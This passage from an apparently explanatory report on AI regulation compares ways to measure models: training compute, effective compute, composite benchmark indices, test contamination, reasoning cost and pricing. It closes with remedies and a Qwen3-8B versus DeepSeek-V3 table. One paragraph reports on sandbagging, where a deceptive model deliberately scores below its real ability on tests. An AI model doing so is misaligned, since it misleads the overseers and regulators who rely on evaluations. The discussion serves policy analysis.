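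Heim and Koessler rate many of the same measures but view training compute more favorably, giving it their highest rating for ease of measurement, difficulty of circumvention and outside verification. They argue that a developer who trains with less compute will usually get a less capable model, so staying below the threshold also reduces the risk. This argument holds for the compute a developer actually uses, but not for the compute it reports. In the invented project with a private teacher, the total for the same model could be reported as 8, 10.5 or 35 units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

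They also recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, partly because later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. A rule limited to pre-training would be easy to check, but reasoning training has since made pre-training compute a much poorer guide.

"Effective compute" is the compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. It is meant to combine better methods and more compute in one number. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP two years after the reference model. If methods improve 1.9-fold a year, the effective compute is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they improve eightfold a year, it is 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 18 times as much. Both rates come from published estimates of algorithmic progress.

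Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute yet, though they think it could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. Companies can use the measure internally, for instance to decide when a model in training needs another round of safety tests, because they know their own methods and can keep the reference fixed. Outsiders would need secret details to check the number, and publishing it could show rivals how far those methods have advanced.

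Composite scores, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, skip the inputs and combine the results of many tests. The method behind the index, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the method fits all the models and benchmarks together, it can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other results link those tests.

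A composite score is harder to inflate than a score on one benchmark. If a developer raises its score by 10 points on one of 20 equally weighted tests, the average rises by half a point. A developer can still benefit from choosing which results to publish, so the measure works best when someone else runs the tests.

### How test scores go wrong

Test questions can leak into the training data. If a model would answer half of a test correctly but has memorised a fifth of the questions, its score rises to 60%. This can happen without the developer intending it, because test questions circulate on the web. Keeping the questions private helps, but then other researchers cannot examine them.

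The amount of reasoning allowed also changes the score. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* reports that an agent solved one coding task 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. On most of the other four tasks, the agent's success rate was near the maximum at every setting, which left little room for improvement. A developer could therefore make extra reasoning look more or less valuable by choosing which tasks to report.

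*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that hidden reasoning accounts for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens, and that higher reasoning effort often improves accuracy only slightly. Readers who see only a model's score can't tell how much it cost to achieve.

Dividing total cost by the number of correct answers combines cost and accuracy in one figure. If an attempt at the coding task above costs 50 cents at low effort and $1 at high effort, a solved task costs $1.06 at low effort and $1.01 at high effort. High effort is therefore slightly cheaper for someone who needs the task solved.

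Prices have their own problem, because a company can change them overnight without changing the model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the ratio of reasoning models' token prices to those of ordinary models fell from 83 to 0.51 within two quarters, and attributes the fall to competition from DeepSeek's R1. Changes in the efficiency of existing models could not explain most of such a fast drop.

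A model can also score below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Heim and Koessler warn that a company could arrange this to avoid regulation, or that a deceptive model could do it by itself. The usual incentive to inflate scores would then reverse. Low scores are hard to interpret even when everyone is honest, because a tester who uses poor prompts may miss an ability the model has. Erben and colleagues add that the tested model might not be the one the company releases.

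### Four remedies

Casper and colleagues propose itemised accounts, which address the biggest weakness of training FLOP: a single total can hide different choices about what to count. Auditors could also compare each item with chip-hours. A developer could still enter false figures, but it would have to make a specific false statement, whereas a vague total would let it choose a convenient definition.

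Casper and colleagues' separate triggers for cost and compute would catch a developer that substitutes one for the other. The invented project used 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate synthetic data. If the developer paid people to write the data instead, its total under the Commission's rules would fall from 10.5 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold. The developer would save about $1 million in computing at Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price, but the writers could cost far more, and their pay would count toward a cost trigger.

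Erben and colleagues see little benefit in cost thresholds. The price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so regulators would have to adjust the threshold for prices as well as for better methods. There is also no standard for counting the cost of staff or experiments. These are good reasons not to replace compute with cost, but weaker reasons not to use cost as a backup. Invoices from outside suppliers are easier to audit than the computing operations they cover, which may be unknown when a developer buys answers from another company's model.

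Heim and Koessler favour a third proposal, which uses compute to select models for testing and capability tests to decide what their developers must do. Testing can exempt a harmless model from the stricter duties, but it can't catch a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold, so the threshold should be fairly low and the duties it triggers light. If crossing the threshold requires only a notice and a set of tests, a developer also has less to gain from staying just below it.

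Erben and colleagues would set the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold that moves with the frontier is harder to plan around, because a developer does not know what its rivals will train. This also makes it harder for an honest developer to know its duties in advance.

The last remedy is to regulate companies instead of individual models, which avoids many disputes over what to count for each model. Casper and colleagues raise a similar idea for families of closely related models. In the invented project, the teacher alone took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company-wide rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover the developer regardless of what it reported for the student. The rule would also count the teacher only once, even if the teacher had five students.

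Company totals are also easier to check, since power bills, chip purchases and cloud contracts belong to companies, not models. At shared sites such as Colossus 2, however, a regulator would need the operator's customer records. The weak point is that the revenue tests in California and New York would exempt a small company from the heaviest duties even if it built a dangerous model cheaply. A company could also divide a project among several legal entities, which is why Casper and colleagues count formal partners as one developer.

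These remedies work best together. Itemised accounts make the compute filter more reliable, capability tests correct some of its mistakes, and company-level duties make any one model's total matter less. A cost trigger is the least important of the four, because a developer can shift costs as easily as compute.

### Figures that would make two models comparable

Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available cost measure and limiting any claim of efficiency to the set-up the researchers tested. For language models, a shorter list would cover most comparisons:

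- total and active parameters, with the embedding table, output head and extra modules listed separately
- training tokens, both unique and including repeats, with the average number of bytes per token
- training FLOP for each stage, including synthetic data and teacher outputs, with chip types and chip-hours
- memory and speed on a named chip, with the precision, passage length and batch size
- scores on the same tests, run by the same outsider at two or more inference budgets, with the cost per correct answer

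The developer has to supply most of the first three items. Outsiders can measure the last two for any open model, but only the scores and costs for a closed one.

Published figures for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3 already fill in part of the list:

| Figure | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 ÷ Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 8.19 billion | 671 billion | 82 |
| Parameters used per token | 7.57 billion | 36.6 billion | 4.8 |
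| Pre-training tokens | 36 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 0.41 |
| Pre-training compute (6 × the two rows above) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.0 |
| Memory at 16 bits | 16 gigabytes | 1,342 gigabytes | 82 |

DeepSeek-V3 is 82 times, twice or less than half as large as the Qwen model, depending on the row of the table. The token counts also come from different tokenizers, so the two companies' training texts may differ in size by more or less than the table suggests. A full comparison would need the compute used for Qwen's synthetic data and for both models' teachers, along with test scores at matching inference budgets.
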